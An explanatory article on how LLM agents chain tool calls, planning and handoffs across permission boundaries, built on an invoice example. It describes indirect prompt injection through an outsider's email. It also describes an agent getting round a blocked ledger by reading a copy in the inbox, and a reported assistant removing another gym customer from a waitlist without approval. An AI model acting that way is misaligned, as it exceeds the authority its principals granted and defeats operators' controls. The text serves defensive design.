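# How LLM agents chain tool calls and planning steps across permission boundaries

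## What is an LLM agent, and what is a permission boundary?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is an LLM that other software runs in a loop. The model's output can request an action, and the software carries it out and returns the result to the model as new text. Organisations use agents to write code, answer customers and handle purchasing, which usually involves more than one system. To process an invoice, for example, an agent might read a mailbox, check the accounts and then write to someone outside the company. Each of those systems has its own owner and its own rules about who may do what. A permission boundary is a point in this sequence where the next action needs rights that the previous one did not, or takes place in a system with different rules.

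The word "agent" was vague for a long time. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, collected 211 definitions from Twitter users and eventually settled on one sentence: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The goal gives the loop a stopping point and can come from a person or another agent. Security researchers tend to use stricter definitions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) also requires an agent to keep track of earlier turns and carry out multi-step plans. Willison's definition is enough for questions about permissions, because an agent reaches other systems through its tools.

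For example, a clerk asks an office assistant, which is an LLM agent, to find out why the invoice from a supplier called Acme is late and to write to Acme about it. The assistant has tools that read a shared inbox, query the company ledger and send email. Outsiders can send email to the inbox. The clerk may read the whole ledger and write to suppliers, but company rules forbid telling one supplier another's prices.

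### The model writes, the harness acts

On its own, a language model cannot open that inbox. It also retains nothing from yesterday's session, as *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out. It can produce the sentence "I have checked the ledger", which looks the same whether or not anything queried the ledger.

The harness is the software around the model that builds its input, runs the actions requested in its output, returns the results and applies the operator's rules. A tool is an operation that the harness makes available to the model, such as a ledger query. The model receives each tool's name, description and list of arguments. A tool call is a structured request that names one tool and gives values for its arguments.

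"The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same division of labour in five steps. In the clerk's case they go like this:

1. The harness sends the model the clerk's message and the list of tools.
2. The model returns a tool call, say a ledger query for Acme.
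3. The harness runs the query.
4. The harness sends the model a second request, which now includes the ledger entries.
5. The model returns a final answer or another tool call, and a further call starts the cycle again.

The harness can block a call between the second step and the third, so an operator can put a check there that does not depend on the model. The operator can't do this for every tool. Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and those operations have usually finished by the time the customer's application receives the call.

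Context is all the text the model receives at one step, including instructions, earlier messages, tool descriptions and tool results. The model works only from this text and what it learned in training. The clerk's request, a stranger's email and forty ledger entries can therefore appear one after another in the same context.

People who build these systems do not fully agree on what the harness includes. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) counts nearly everything outside the model, including where the agent stores its state and when it must stop. Some authors use "scaffold" for what developers put together before a run (instructions, tool definitions) and reserve "harness" for the software that then executes it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) finds that the two overlap in practice, because the harness keeps rebuilding the scaffold's contents during the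 run. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, is a concrete example of a harness. Its documentation, cited in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

The wider definition is more useful here because what a model can do depends on everything around it. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, for instance, has settings named "Ask for approval", "Approve for me" and "Full Access". *AuthorityLens* (2026) treats each setting as a separate case to measure because who may do what can differ fundamentally between them. Any account of what a model is allowed to do therefore has to specify the harness and its settings.

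The last part is the credential, a secret or token that a system accepts as proof of identity or permission. The ledger responds to the assistant's query because the software making the query presents a valid token. The ledger does not receive the clerk's request or the text that led the model to produce the query.

### Who is asking, and whether they may

A principal is a person, organisation or program on whose behalf an action takes place. In the Acme task, the clerk and the company that employs the clerk are both principals. Papers on access control often use the word more widely. *AuthorityLens*, for example, defines a principal as anyone, human or LLM-based, who holds authorizations and is accountable for their use, which could make the assistant a principal too.

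Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether that party may carry it out. The ledger authenticates when it checks the token, and it authorizes when it looks up whether the token's holder may read supplier accounts. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, also distinguishes rules about actions, which govern who may read a record, from rules about information, which govern what may happen to the contents afterwards. The company's ban on passing on prices is a rule about information, so checking who may open the ledger does not enforce it.

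Two older terms from computer security are also needed here, and the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines both. One is *least privilege*, which means that a system should give users, and any process acting for them, only the access that their tasks require. This rule is easy to break by accident. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written by six national cyber agencies, gives the example of a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings when it only needs those of the person asking.

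A security domain is a set of systems and data under one owner and one set of access rules. NIST's *security domain* entry lists several definitions, most of which refer to a common security policy or a single authority. Domains have little to do with physical location, so two databases on the same machine can belong to different domains if different people decide who can access them.

### Permission and authority

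An agent has permission to do whatever the technical controls allow, but it has authority to do only what a principal has agreed it may do for a given task.

When an owner lends a neighbour a house key, permission is what the key lets the neighbour do, and authority is what the owner has agreed to. A neighbour who comes in to water the plants can also walk into the study and read the letters on the desk, though the owner never agreed to that, so the neighbour's permission is wider than their authority. If the owner also asks for a parcel to be brought in from the shed but forgets to leave the shed key, the neighbour has the authority to fetch it but lacks the permission.

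Let *P* be the set of actions that the controls allow and *A* the set that the principal has agreed to. An agent does its job in the overlap, *P* ∩ *A*. If an action is in *A* but not in *P*, it fails, and somebody will probably notice and complain. The controls don't stop actions that are in *P* but not in *A*. Overreach is any action outside *A*, whether or not it is in *P*.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes between what an agent can technically do, what its principal has authorised, and the role that its instructions assign to it. Telling a model that it is a research assistant may steer its behaviour but does not remove any access. If the agent has a tool that can place orders with a broker, it can still produce a valid order.

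Terminology varies between papers. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* uses "authority" to mean everything a principal may access and bring about, and "grant" to mean the share of that authority a user delegates to an agent for one task. The grant is the closest match to "authority" as used above.

Permissions are written down in settings that an administrator can inspect, but authority is harder to determine because people rarely spell out everything a task involves. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, has long dealt with this problem. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that an agent's actual authority includes implied authority, meaning whatever the agent "reasonably understands" the task to need. The clerk never told the assistant to read earlier emails from Acme, but nobody would object if it did. Its authority to read the correspondence with Acme's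 competitors is much more doubtful, even though the inbox tool would return those emails too.

An agent can be technically able to do something it isn't authorized to do, as a minor case from Australia shows. In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym permitted, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The booking system allowed both changes, but the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it.

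Users seem to care about this gap. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a follow-up survey of software practitioners, found that practitioners judge an agent's action partly by whether it matches what they wanted and whether they can undo it. It recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for, and keep the boundary in place when the agent changes its plan.

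### Instructions from strangers

Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. In the indirect form, the writer has no access to the agent and only needs to leave the text where the agent will read it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the weakness to how models work. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from other text. Programmers can now prevent a comparable problem in databases by passing data separately from commands, but David C thinks it very possible that language models will never get an equally complete fix.

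If the model cannot reliably tell the two apart, something else has to determine what counts as permission. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proposes the rule "Context informs; grants authorize." The assistant may use an email from Acme to identify the disputed invoice, but the email should not expand what the assistant is allowed to do, however official it sounds.

### Where the boundaries lie in the Acme task

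The clerk's request takes the assistant through three security domains.

| Security domain | Who sets the rules | What the assistant can do there | What others can do there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared inbox | The company's office team | Read messages | Anyone with the address can write to it |
| Company ledger | The finance department | Query entries | Staff with the right access can read it; outsiders cannot |
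| Acme's mail system | Acme | Deliver an email | Acme's staff can read, keep and forward what arrives |

One boundary lies between the inbox and the ledger, because reading mail and reading the accounts require separate permissions. Another lies between the ledger and Acme's mail system. Mistakes across this one are harder to undo, because the company cannot take back what Acme has already read. Outsiders' mail also crosses a boundary when it arrives in the inbox. The assistant takes no action at that point, but the text will later become part of its context.

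If an outside firm hosts the model, that firm's servers are another domain, because every request sends them the context. The example assumes the company has already agreed to terms for this.

A valid permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives the example of a document that someone may open but not transmit. The clerk may both read the ledger and write to suppliers, but has no authority to put one supplier's prices into a letter to another. Neither tool enforces that rule. The ledger tool returns prices to anyone entitled to see them, and the email tool sends whatever text it receives, so the assistant's permissions are wider than its authority at the boundary with Acme. Elsewhere, its permissions may be narrower than its authority. If the delay turns out to be caused by a missing delivery note in the warehouse system,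 the clerk would surely want the assistant to look there, but it has no tool that reaches that system.

### An order of steps that nobody wrote down

A conventional program could do part of this job. It would search the inbox for Acme's invoice number, fetch one ledger entry, fill in a template and send it. A programmer would choose the order of these steps, and a reviewer could read the code before it ran to see which systems it would access and what it would send to each.

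Nobody can draw up the same list for the assistant, because its next step depends on what the model produces from the context, and part of the context comes from outside the company. If Acme's last email mentions a second invoice, the assistant may query the ledger for that one too. If the email says a price change is the cause, the assistant may start comparing prices, perhaps across suppliers. This can happen even when the email isn't malicious. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) identifies this as a security-relevant property of agents, whose sequence of tool calls emerges during the run from context that includes retrieved documents, tool outputs and messages from other agents.

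This makes least privilege hard to apply, since the principle assumes that somebody knows what the task requires. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how an organisation should set least privilege for an agent when it cannot fully predict, at deployment, which actions the agent will need. If an operator grants only the rights for the expected steps, the assistant will stall whenever an invoice is late for an unusual reason. Granting every right the assistant might need avoids the stalling, but gives it rights that it won't use on most runs.

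## How does an agent choose tools, use their results and revise its plan?

The Acme assistant gets from the inbox to the ledger, and from there to Acme's mail system, through a short loop that the harness runs. In pseudocode:

```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + user's request
repeat:
    output = model(context)
    add output to context
    if output has no tool calls:
        return output to the user
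    for each call in output:
        if the tool or its arguments are invalid:
            result = error message
        else if the operator's rules forbid the call:
            result = refusal message
        else:
            result = run(call)
        add result to context
    if the turn limit or the budget has run out:
        stop
```

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* defines a "turn" as one pass through the loop that includes tool calls. A quick question may take one or two turns, while a large change to a codebase can involve dozens of tool calls.

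### Building the context

The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness must resend the whole context on every turn. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), the first request from OpenAI's Codex includes general instructions, the tool definitions, a description of the sandbox (an isolated environment that limits which files and networks the agent's actions can reach), the current folder and finally the user's message. Each message has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. System messages rank highest, followed by developer, user and assistant messages. Models learn this ranking in training, so it influences their behaviour but doesn't guarantee that they will follow it.

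Tool definitions rank near the top in instruction priority because OpenAI inserts them into the system message, in a syntax its models were trained on. Many tools come from outside companies, whose text then sits next to the operator's own instructions.

In the Acme task, the definition of the ledger tool could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "query_ledger",
  "description": "Returns ledger entries for one supplier. Does not change them.",
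  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "supplier": {"type": "string", "description": "Name as shown in the ledger"},
      "invoice": {"type": "string", "description": "Invoice number, if known"}
    },
    "required": ["supplier"]
  }
}
```

The last part is the schema, a formal list of the arguments, their types and which of them a call must include. A call to this tool could then be:

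```json
{
  "name": "query_ledger",
  "arguments": {"supplier": "Acme", "invoice": "4417"}
}
```

A whole run might then add the following to the context, from top to bottom:

| Message | Who supplies it | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator | Instructions and the definitions of `search_inbox`, `query_ledger` and `send_email` |
| 2 | The clerk | The request to find out why Acme's invoice is late and write to Acme |
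| 3 | The model | A call to `search_inbox` for recent messages from Acme |
| 4 | The inbox | Two emails, one of which gives the invoice number, 4417 |
| 5 | The model | The ledger call shown above |
| 6 | The ledger | An entry showing that the invoice is on hold because it lacks a purchase order number |
| 7 | The model | A call to `send_email` with a letter asking Acme for the number |
| 8 | The mail system | Confirmation that it accepted the letter |
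| 9 | The model | A summary for the clerk, with no tool call, which ends the loop |

The harness called the model four times here, and each time the input contained every earlier message. The ledger query used a number from an email that somebody outside the company wrote.

A model can also request several calls in one turn, choosing all of them before it receives any results. Claude Code can run read-only calls in parallel, but it runs calls that change something one at a time.

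A model can only take in so much text at once, so when a conversation passes a certain length, Codex replaces the accumulated messages with a shorter set that represents what has happened so far. This could drop limits on what the assistant is allowed to do. If the clerk said early on that the assistant should not contact Acme's sales team, the model will have that limit later only if the shorter set includes it.

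### What influences the choice of tool

The model does not see the code behind a tool, so it chooses based on the name, description and schema. Small differences in these can strongly affect its choice. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, tested five models on common tasks such as sending an email. In each trial, they offered the model two, three or five tools that could all do the job and differed in only one respect. When two email tools were identical except that one called its recipient field `recipient_id` instead of `to`, the models picked the renamed tool in only 1–10% of trials. Calling the field `receiver` had a much smaller effect (35–51%). The models probably chose `recipient_id` less often because it suggests an internal identifier, and the request contained an email address.

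The models also tended to pick tools by their place in the list, so Li and colleagues estimated the effects of position and tool features together. In their model, the probability of choosing tool *i* is proportional to exp(*βx*ᵢ + *γ*ᵢ), where *x*ᵢ is 1 if the tool has the feature under test and 0 otherwise, *β* is the effect of that feature and *γ*ᵢ is the effect of the tool's position. Among the statistically significant effects, the median size of *β* was 3.82 for schemas and 1.48 for server names, enough to change the odds of selection by factors of about 46 and 4.4. Descriptions that explained the arguments also usually helped, while the effects of tool names were weak and inconsistent.

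Two interchangeable email tools may belong to different companies. A field name that affects which tool the agent chooses can therefore affect which company handles the letter to Acme, even when the clerk's request is the same.

The models did respond to real requirements. When a request involved sending a copy to a second person and only one tool had a field for it, all five models chose that tool, even when it was listed second. Li and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could, so models that reason at length before a call may be less sensitive to wording.

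*Advertising to Agents* (2026) found that praise such as "world-class" in a tool's description also shifted which tools models chose, and that verifiable claims had no more effect than praise. In 16% of trials, one small model picked a tool whose numeric limit, stated only in the description's prose, was too low for the job. This rose to 51% when the description contained several phrases of praise. Together with the result on copied emails, this suggests that developers should put hard requirements in the schema where they can, although the two experiments used different tasks.

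The number of tools also affects how well an agent chooses between them. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 at the start of a turn, while Anthropic's *Tool search tool* reports that Claude's accuracy drops significantly beyond 30–50. A common remedy is to let the model search a catalogue and load only the few definitions it needs. This also saves context space, since a typical set-up with five services can use about 55,000 tokens on definitions before any work begins. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right tool 93.1% of the time from a list whose length varied with the request, compared with 87.1% from a fixed list of five. The drawback of searching is that the model can choose only from the tools the search returns. If the ledger tool is not among them, the model has to search again or manage without the ledger.

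Earlier steps narrow the choice further. *AutoTool* (2025) found that an agent's next tool is often predictable from its last one. In the runs analysed, `look_around` followed `go_to` in 88.7% of cases. Operators could use such patterns to work out which permissions an agent usually needs, but the patterns are less useful for the other 11.3% of cases, where the agent is more likely to need something that nobody planned for.

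### What code enforces and what it leaves to the model

Developers can take some of these decisions away from the model. The table shows how far that goes for each part of a run.

| Part of the run | What code can fix | What the model still determines |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tool | Which tools are available, or that the model must call a particular one | Which available tool to call, if any |
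| Form of the arguments | Field names, types and lists of permitted values | Which permitted value to use |
| Content of the arguments | Any value that the harness fills in itself | Everything else, such as the text of an email |
| Execution | Whether a call runs | What to try after a refusal |
| Stopping | Limits on turns or spending | When the task is complete |

OpenAI has a "strict" setting that makes calls conform to the schema. With it, the assistant cannot omit the supplier's name from a ledger query or put a number where the name should be. It can still name the wrong supplier, because the wrong name is also a valid string. OpenAI therefore advises developers not to have the model fill in arguments that their software already knows. If the harness took "Acme" from the clerk's request and inserted it into every ledger query, no email in the inbox could change which supplier's account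 the assistant reads.

The `allowed_tools` setting does different things in different systems. In OpenAI's interface, it restricts the model to the listed tools. In Anthropic's agent software, the listed tools run without approval, while other tools remain available but need approval. A developer who moved from OpenAI's interface to Anthropic's software and assumed the setting worked the same way would leave the assistant with more tools than intended.

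A tool's author can label it read-only, but the label is only a hint and doesn't stop the tool from changing data. Claude Code uses the label when deciding whether to run calls in parallel, but Anthropic tells developers not to rely on it for security decisions. The sentence "Does not change them" in the ledger tool's description doesn't stop that tool from making changes either.

A sandbox may also cover only some of an agent's tools. The Codex sandbox applies to the built-in tool that runs commands on the user's computer. According to Bolin, tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. An agent may therefore be unable to write to a folder through one tool but still able to reach an outside system through another.

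### One step at a time

Before 2022, researchers mostly studied reasoning in text and taking actions separately. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined the two. The model first writes a thought, such as which fact it still lacks. This changes only the model's context. The model then writes an action, such as a Wikipedia search, and receives the result as an observation before writing its next thought.

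On a question-answering test, the model answered 27.4% of questions correctly when it used both thoughts and actions, and 25.7% when it used actions alone. It did slightly better, at 29.4%, when it reasoned without searching. Combining thoughts and actions was more successful on tasks that require many actions. It beat systems trained for a text-based game by 34 percentage points and systems trained for a simulated shopping site by 10.

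*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for these gains. Based on its experiments, it attributes them to worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the test problems, not to alternating between thoughts and actions. Trivial changes to the examples, such as substituting synonyms, could make the method perform worse.

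That objection is weaker for models trained to call tools. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (June 2023) introduced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 trained this way. Willison described the feature at the time as effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern. The announcement warned of prompt injection through a tool's output and recommended that applications ask the user before sending an email or making a purchase.

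By default, current agents still choose each tool call after seeing the result of the previous one. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to fix some failing tests. Claude runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them and runs the tests again. It could not have known at the start which line to edit. This flexibility also gives outside text its greatest influence, because an email that arrives at the second step can affect every step after it.

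### Planning first

An agent can also write out its steps before it acts. The plan for the Acme task might be to find the invoice number, look up the invoice and then write to Acme. How firmly the plan constrains the agent depends on how the harness uses it.

Codex has an `update_plan` tool that the model uses to record and revise a plan. In the loop Bolin describes, the harness carries out the model's tool calls without comparing them with the plan. Such a plan is just text in the context. It may keep the model on task, but the model can change the plan after reading an email, or depart from it without changing it.

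Claude Code's plan mode separates planning from action more strictly. Claude explores and proposes changes, but any edit to a file requires approval, so the user can inspect the plan first. However, the agent has usually read outside text while preparing the plan, and that text may have shaped it. If the agent goes back to working one step at a time after approval, outside text can also change its later steps.

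A stricter harness could fix the sequence of calls and refuse any others, a defence some developers use. Text that the agent reads after the sequence is fixed cannot add a step, but it can still affect the content of the remaining steps, including what the assistant writes to Acme.

### Writing a program

The model can also write a short program that calls several tools. If the clerk wanted a list of all of Acme's late invoices, the program might be:

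```
entries = query_ledger(supplier = "Acme")
late = entries with status "on hold"
output the invoice number and reason for each entry in late
```

In OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, the model writes JavaScript programs that call tools, and OpenAI runs them in an isolated environment without direct network access. When a program calls a tool that belongs to the developer's application, it pauses until the application runs the call and returns the result. Anthropic offers a similar feature with the same kind of pause.

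The results go to the program first, so the model doesn't have to read a thousand ledger entries to find three late invoices. This also limits the effect of outside text, because while the program runs, a sentence in a ledger entry is only data and cannot make the model write a different program. It can still affect a later call if the program uses it as an argument or tests it in a condition. Once the program finishes, its output goes into the model's context, so any text a supplier typed in the "reason" field can influence the next turn.

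OpenAI recommends programs for stages with a predictable flow and direct calls where each result requires fresh judgement. It also recommends direct calls by default for anything that writes data or needs approval, "to preserve a clear authorization boundary". The application should check permissions on every call, whether the model made it directly or through a program. An agent can combine these methods, for example by keeping a plan, working through it step by step and writing a program for the repetitive part.

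### Connecting tools with MCP

Each tool in the Acme example could come from a different company, and without a shared format the developer would have to write a separate connection for each. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, provides that format (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). It has since become the common way to connect tools to agents. The main developer kits are downloaded nearly half a billion times a month, according to the maintainers' announcement of the latest revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports more than 950 servers in Claude's directory.

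An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and an MCP client is the part of an application that connects to it. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns the name, description and schema of each tool. The harness adds these to the model's context. When the model calls a tool, the client sends the tool's name and arguments to the server in a `tools/call` request. The server replies with the result and a field showing whether an error occurred, and the harness passes the result to the model.

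Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the final specification, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them on its own. It recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but applications can connect to a server without offering this option. Where the connection runs also affects what the operator can check. OpenAI's *Integrations and observability* distinguishes public servers that the model reaches through OpenAI from local or private servers that the developer's software connects to. With local or private servers, the developer keeps control of approvals and network boundaries.

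The list of tools can depend on the credential sent with the request, and it can also change during a run. Servers can notify clients of such changes, but Bolin points out that when Codex updates the list mid-conversation, OpenAI's servers must redo computation they could otherwise have reused. The agent may therefore have different tools from the ones an operator reviewed earlier.

### What changed in July 2026

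Until July 2026, a client that used MCP over the web typically began by opening a session. The server could issue a session identifier, which every later request had to include and which tied the client to one copy of the server. The revision of 28 July 2026 removed both the opening exchange and the session. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, each request now includes its own protocol version and a description of what the client supports, so any copy of the server can answer it. The revision also tightened the authorization rules and standardised some fields for tracing.

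Some tasks still need the server to keep information between calls. The specification suggests using a handle, an identifier that one tool returns and another accepts. For instance, a mail server could offer a `create_draft` tool that returns `draft_81` and a `send_draft` tool that takes `draft_81` as an argument. The protocol treats the handle as ordinary text, and the model has to copy it from the first result into the second call.

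Session identifiers used to be sent in a part of the request that the model did not see. Handles are in the model's context, which the maintainers consider an advantage because the model can pass them from one tool to another, but it can also pass the wrong one. The specification's guidance, which is not binding, therefore describes a handle as "a name, not a capability". Knowing that a draft exists should not be enough to send it, and a server that authenticates its callers should check on every call whether the caller may use the handle. A server without authentication cannot make that check, so anyone who obtains a handle can use it. For these servers, the guidance recommends handles that are hard to guess and expire after a limited time.

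The revision also changed how a server requests missing information, such as confirmation before it deletes something. The server now returns a result of type `input_required` with its questions, and the client resends the original request with the answers. The May announcement of the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026) spelled the type `inputRequired`, so software written from that text needs to be corrected.

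Some outside checks are also easier now because web requests carry the tool's name in a header, where a company's network gateway can read it without parsing the whole message. The gateway could block every call to `send_email`, whatever the model had read. But it would have to examine the text to block only emails that contain another supplier's prices.

### When a call fails

MCP separates failures into two kinds. A protocol error means the request itself is wrong, for example because it names a tool that does not exist. A tool execution error means the tool received the request but could not complete it, perhaps because a date was in the past. Clients should pass tool execution errors to the model, which can often correct the arguments and try again.

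A corrected call may do something slightly different from the call it replaces. Suppose the ledger returns an error because it has no supplier called "Acme", and the model tries "Acme Holdings", which is a separate company. The query succeeds and the harness detects no error, but the assistant is now reading an account that the clerk never asked about.

A lost connection can also cause a tool call to run twice. Under the July revision, a client can no longer resume a broken response and has to send the request again as a new one. If the mail system had already sent the letter when the connection failed, Acme could receive it twice. OpenAI recommends making calls idempotent where possible, so that repeating one has no further effect. It also suggests a fixed limit on retries in programs that call tools.

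Some runs get stuck. Yao and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers from ReAct by hand and classed 47% as reasoning errors, a category that included repeating the same thoughts and actions without escaping the loop. Another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble recovering. These figures come from a 2022 model, so they are a poor guide to how often current agents fail, but developers still need a way to end a run from outside. Strands Agents, another framework for building agents, can stop a run when it reaches a maximum number of turns or tokens. Anthropic's software has comparable limits on turns and spending, but neither applies unless the developer sets it.

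Refusals are the most important case for permission boundaries. When Claude Code blocks a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of the result. According to Anthropic, Claude then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Trying something else is often what the user wants. For example, if the ledger system is down, the assistant may find the invoice's status in an earlier email.

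The same behaviour is undesirable when the finance department has deliberately closed the ledger to the assistant. The inbox may contain a copy of the same account, and the harness will allow the assistant to retrieve it because it checks the new call against the rules for the inbox, which permit it. The assistant can then read information that the finance department meant to withhold. An operator can word the rejection message to tell the model to ask the clerk before trying anything else, but the model may not comply. An operator who needs certainty has to have the harness pause or end the run.

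## What passes from one agent to another when work is handed over?

So far a single agent has handled the whole Acme task. The company could instead have one agent read the inbox and the ledger and another write the letter. The second agent would have only its own instructions and whatever the first agent passed on, so it might write to Acme without knowing a rule that applied to the task from the start.

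In a handoff, one agent passes a task, or control of a conversation, to another. OpenAI uses the word more narrowly, to mean a transfer of the conversation. An orchestrator is an agent that divides up a task and gives parts of it to other agents, called subagents.

### Who stays in control

OpenAI's Agents SDK is a software kit for building agents. An agent in this kit is a set of instructions plus some tools, as Willison explained in *OpenAI Agents SDK* (2025), and it can hand over to another agent almost as if it were calling a tool. The model does in fact see the other agent as one more tool. According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, an agent named Refund Agent appears in the model's tool list as `transfer_to_refund_agent`. With a letter-writing agent, the transfer would go like this:

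1. The assistant's model returns a call to `transfer_to_letter_writer`, in the same form as a call to `query_ledger`.
2. The harness adds a result that contains only the new agent's name.
3. The harness calls the model again with the conversation so far, but with the letter writer's instructions and tools instead of the assistant's.
4. The letter writer replies to the clerk directly.

The model can attach a few details to the call, such as a reason and a priority. The harness passes these to a function the developer wrote, which might log them. They don't replace the history, so adding a `summary` field does not limit what the letter writer reads.

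A developer who wants the assistant to stay in charge can give it the letter writer as an ordinary tool. The assistant calls the tool, gets a draft back and decides what to do with it. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* treats the choice between a transfer and a tool call as a choice about which agent is responsible for the final answer to the user. The specialist takes on that responsibility after a transfer, but a manager that calls specialists as tools keeps it.

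Claude Code also leaves the main agent in charge, but its subagents work more independently. Claude starts a subagent by calling the `Agent` tool with a written task. By default, the subagent works in the background in its own context while the main conversation continues. It can take many turns and start subagents of its own, up to three layers below the main conversation. Only its final message returns to Claude, which may summarise it for the user, according to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*.

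OpenAI has a beta feature that runs a similar tree of agents on its own servers, with three subagents active at once by default and no fixed limit on depth. Every agent in the tree has the same tools, whereas in Claude Code a developer can give each subagent its own list of tools. Someone who moved a design from Claude Code to OpenAI's feature could therefore give an email-sending tool to a subagent that was only supposed to read the inbox.

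### When the other agent belongs to another company

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different organisations work together. Google released it in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026. In August it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that also hosts MCP, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). MCP connects agents to tools rather than to each other.

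Suppose Acme needs the letter in Portuguese and the company uses a translation firm's agent. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the four objects involved. The firm publishes an agent card, a file that lists the agent's skills and how to reach it and authenticate. The company's agent sends a message, and the firm's agent usually opens a task, which has an ID and a status such as "working" or "input required". The task's output, here the translated letter, is called an artifact.

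The company's agent can track the task's progress, answer questions and ask to cancel the task, but the firm's agent controls the steps. A2A treats the firm's agent as opaque, so the company's agent doesn't learn its tools, model or plan. The firm's agent could send the letter to another service without the company's agent finding out. The company can write "do not share this letter" in its message, but A2A gives it no way to check whether anything enforces that instruction.

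### What travels with the task

When one agent transfers work to another in OpenAI's SDK, the new agent sees the entire conversation unless the developer adds a filter, for example one that removes all tool calls, according to OpenAI's Python guide. The conversation does not include the first agent's instructions. A restriction the clerk typed therefore reaches the letter writer, but one the developer wrote into the assistant's instructions does not, unless the developer also added it to the letter writer's instructions.

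A new subagent in Claude Code sees none of the conversation unless it is a fork, which starts with a copy of the whole conversation and the same instructions and tools. Any other subagent starts with its own instructions, the task that Claude wrote and, in most cases, a file of standing instructions for the project. The built-in subagents for exploring and planning start without that file. Anthropic reasons that they don't need most of the rules, because Claude still has the rules in the main conversation when it reads their results. If a rule must reach the subagent, Anthropic advises the user to restate it when asking Claude to delegate.

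| What may travel | Transfer in OpenAI's Agents SDK | New subagent in Claude Code (not a fork) | Task sent through A2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's words | Yes, in the history | Only what Claude repeats in the task | Only what the client puts in its messages |
| Earlier history | All of it, unless a filter removes some | None | Only what the client puts in its messages |
| Restrictions | Those in the conversation, but not those in the first agent's instructions | Those in the project file, in most cases, and any that Claude restates | Only as text in a message |
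| Tools | The new agent has its own | Most of the main agent's, or a shorter list that the developer sets | The remote agent has its own, which the client cannot see |
| Credentials | They stay with the software that runs the tools | The subagent can use the main session's connections to tool servers | The client authenticates as the agent card requires |
| Record of where text came from | Message roles survive by default | Claude's task message replaces the original roles | The client's message has the role "user" in Ghumare's sample code |

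A shorter tool list may restrict a subagent less than it seems to. Anthropic gives the example of a code reviewer that has no editing tools but can still change files through the command line. If the main conversation is in a mode that accepts edits automatically, its subagents run in that mode too, whatever permission mode their own definitions specify. When a background subagent asks for approval and the user grants it for the rest of the session, the grant also covers the main conversation.

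None of this determines whether the credentials behind the tools narrow as work passes down the chain. Muruaga points out that a system can record who delegated to whom without reducing anyone's authority.

Guardrails, the Agents SDK's checks on text going into or coming out of an agent, don't always apply after a handoff either. According to a mirrored copy of *Handoffs*, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain of transfers, and output guardrails run only for the agent that gives the final answer. An input guardrail attached to the letter writer would therefore not run when the assistant transferred the conversation. The guide recommends checks around individual tool calls for this situation.

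### Message roles and lost origins

Each message has a role that indicates where the text came from and affects how much weight the model gives it. System messages contain the operator's instructions, user messages contain requests, assistant messages contain the model's earlier output, and tool messages contain what the tools returned.

Roles matter because the right way to treat a sentence can depend on who wrote it. "Include last year's prices" is a request if it comes from the clerk, but only text written by Acme if it's in an email that the inbox tool returned. The model can't independently check who wrote a message, so it depends on the harness to label the message correctly.

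A message's role shows how it entered the current context, but not necessarily where its words came from. When the assistant copies a sentence from Acme's email into a task for a subagent, the sentence moves from a tool message to a user message and loses the label that marked it as outside text.

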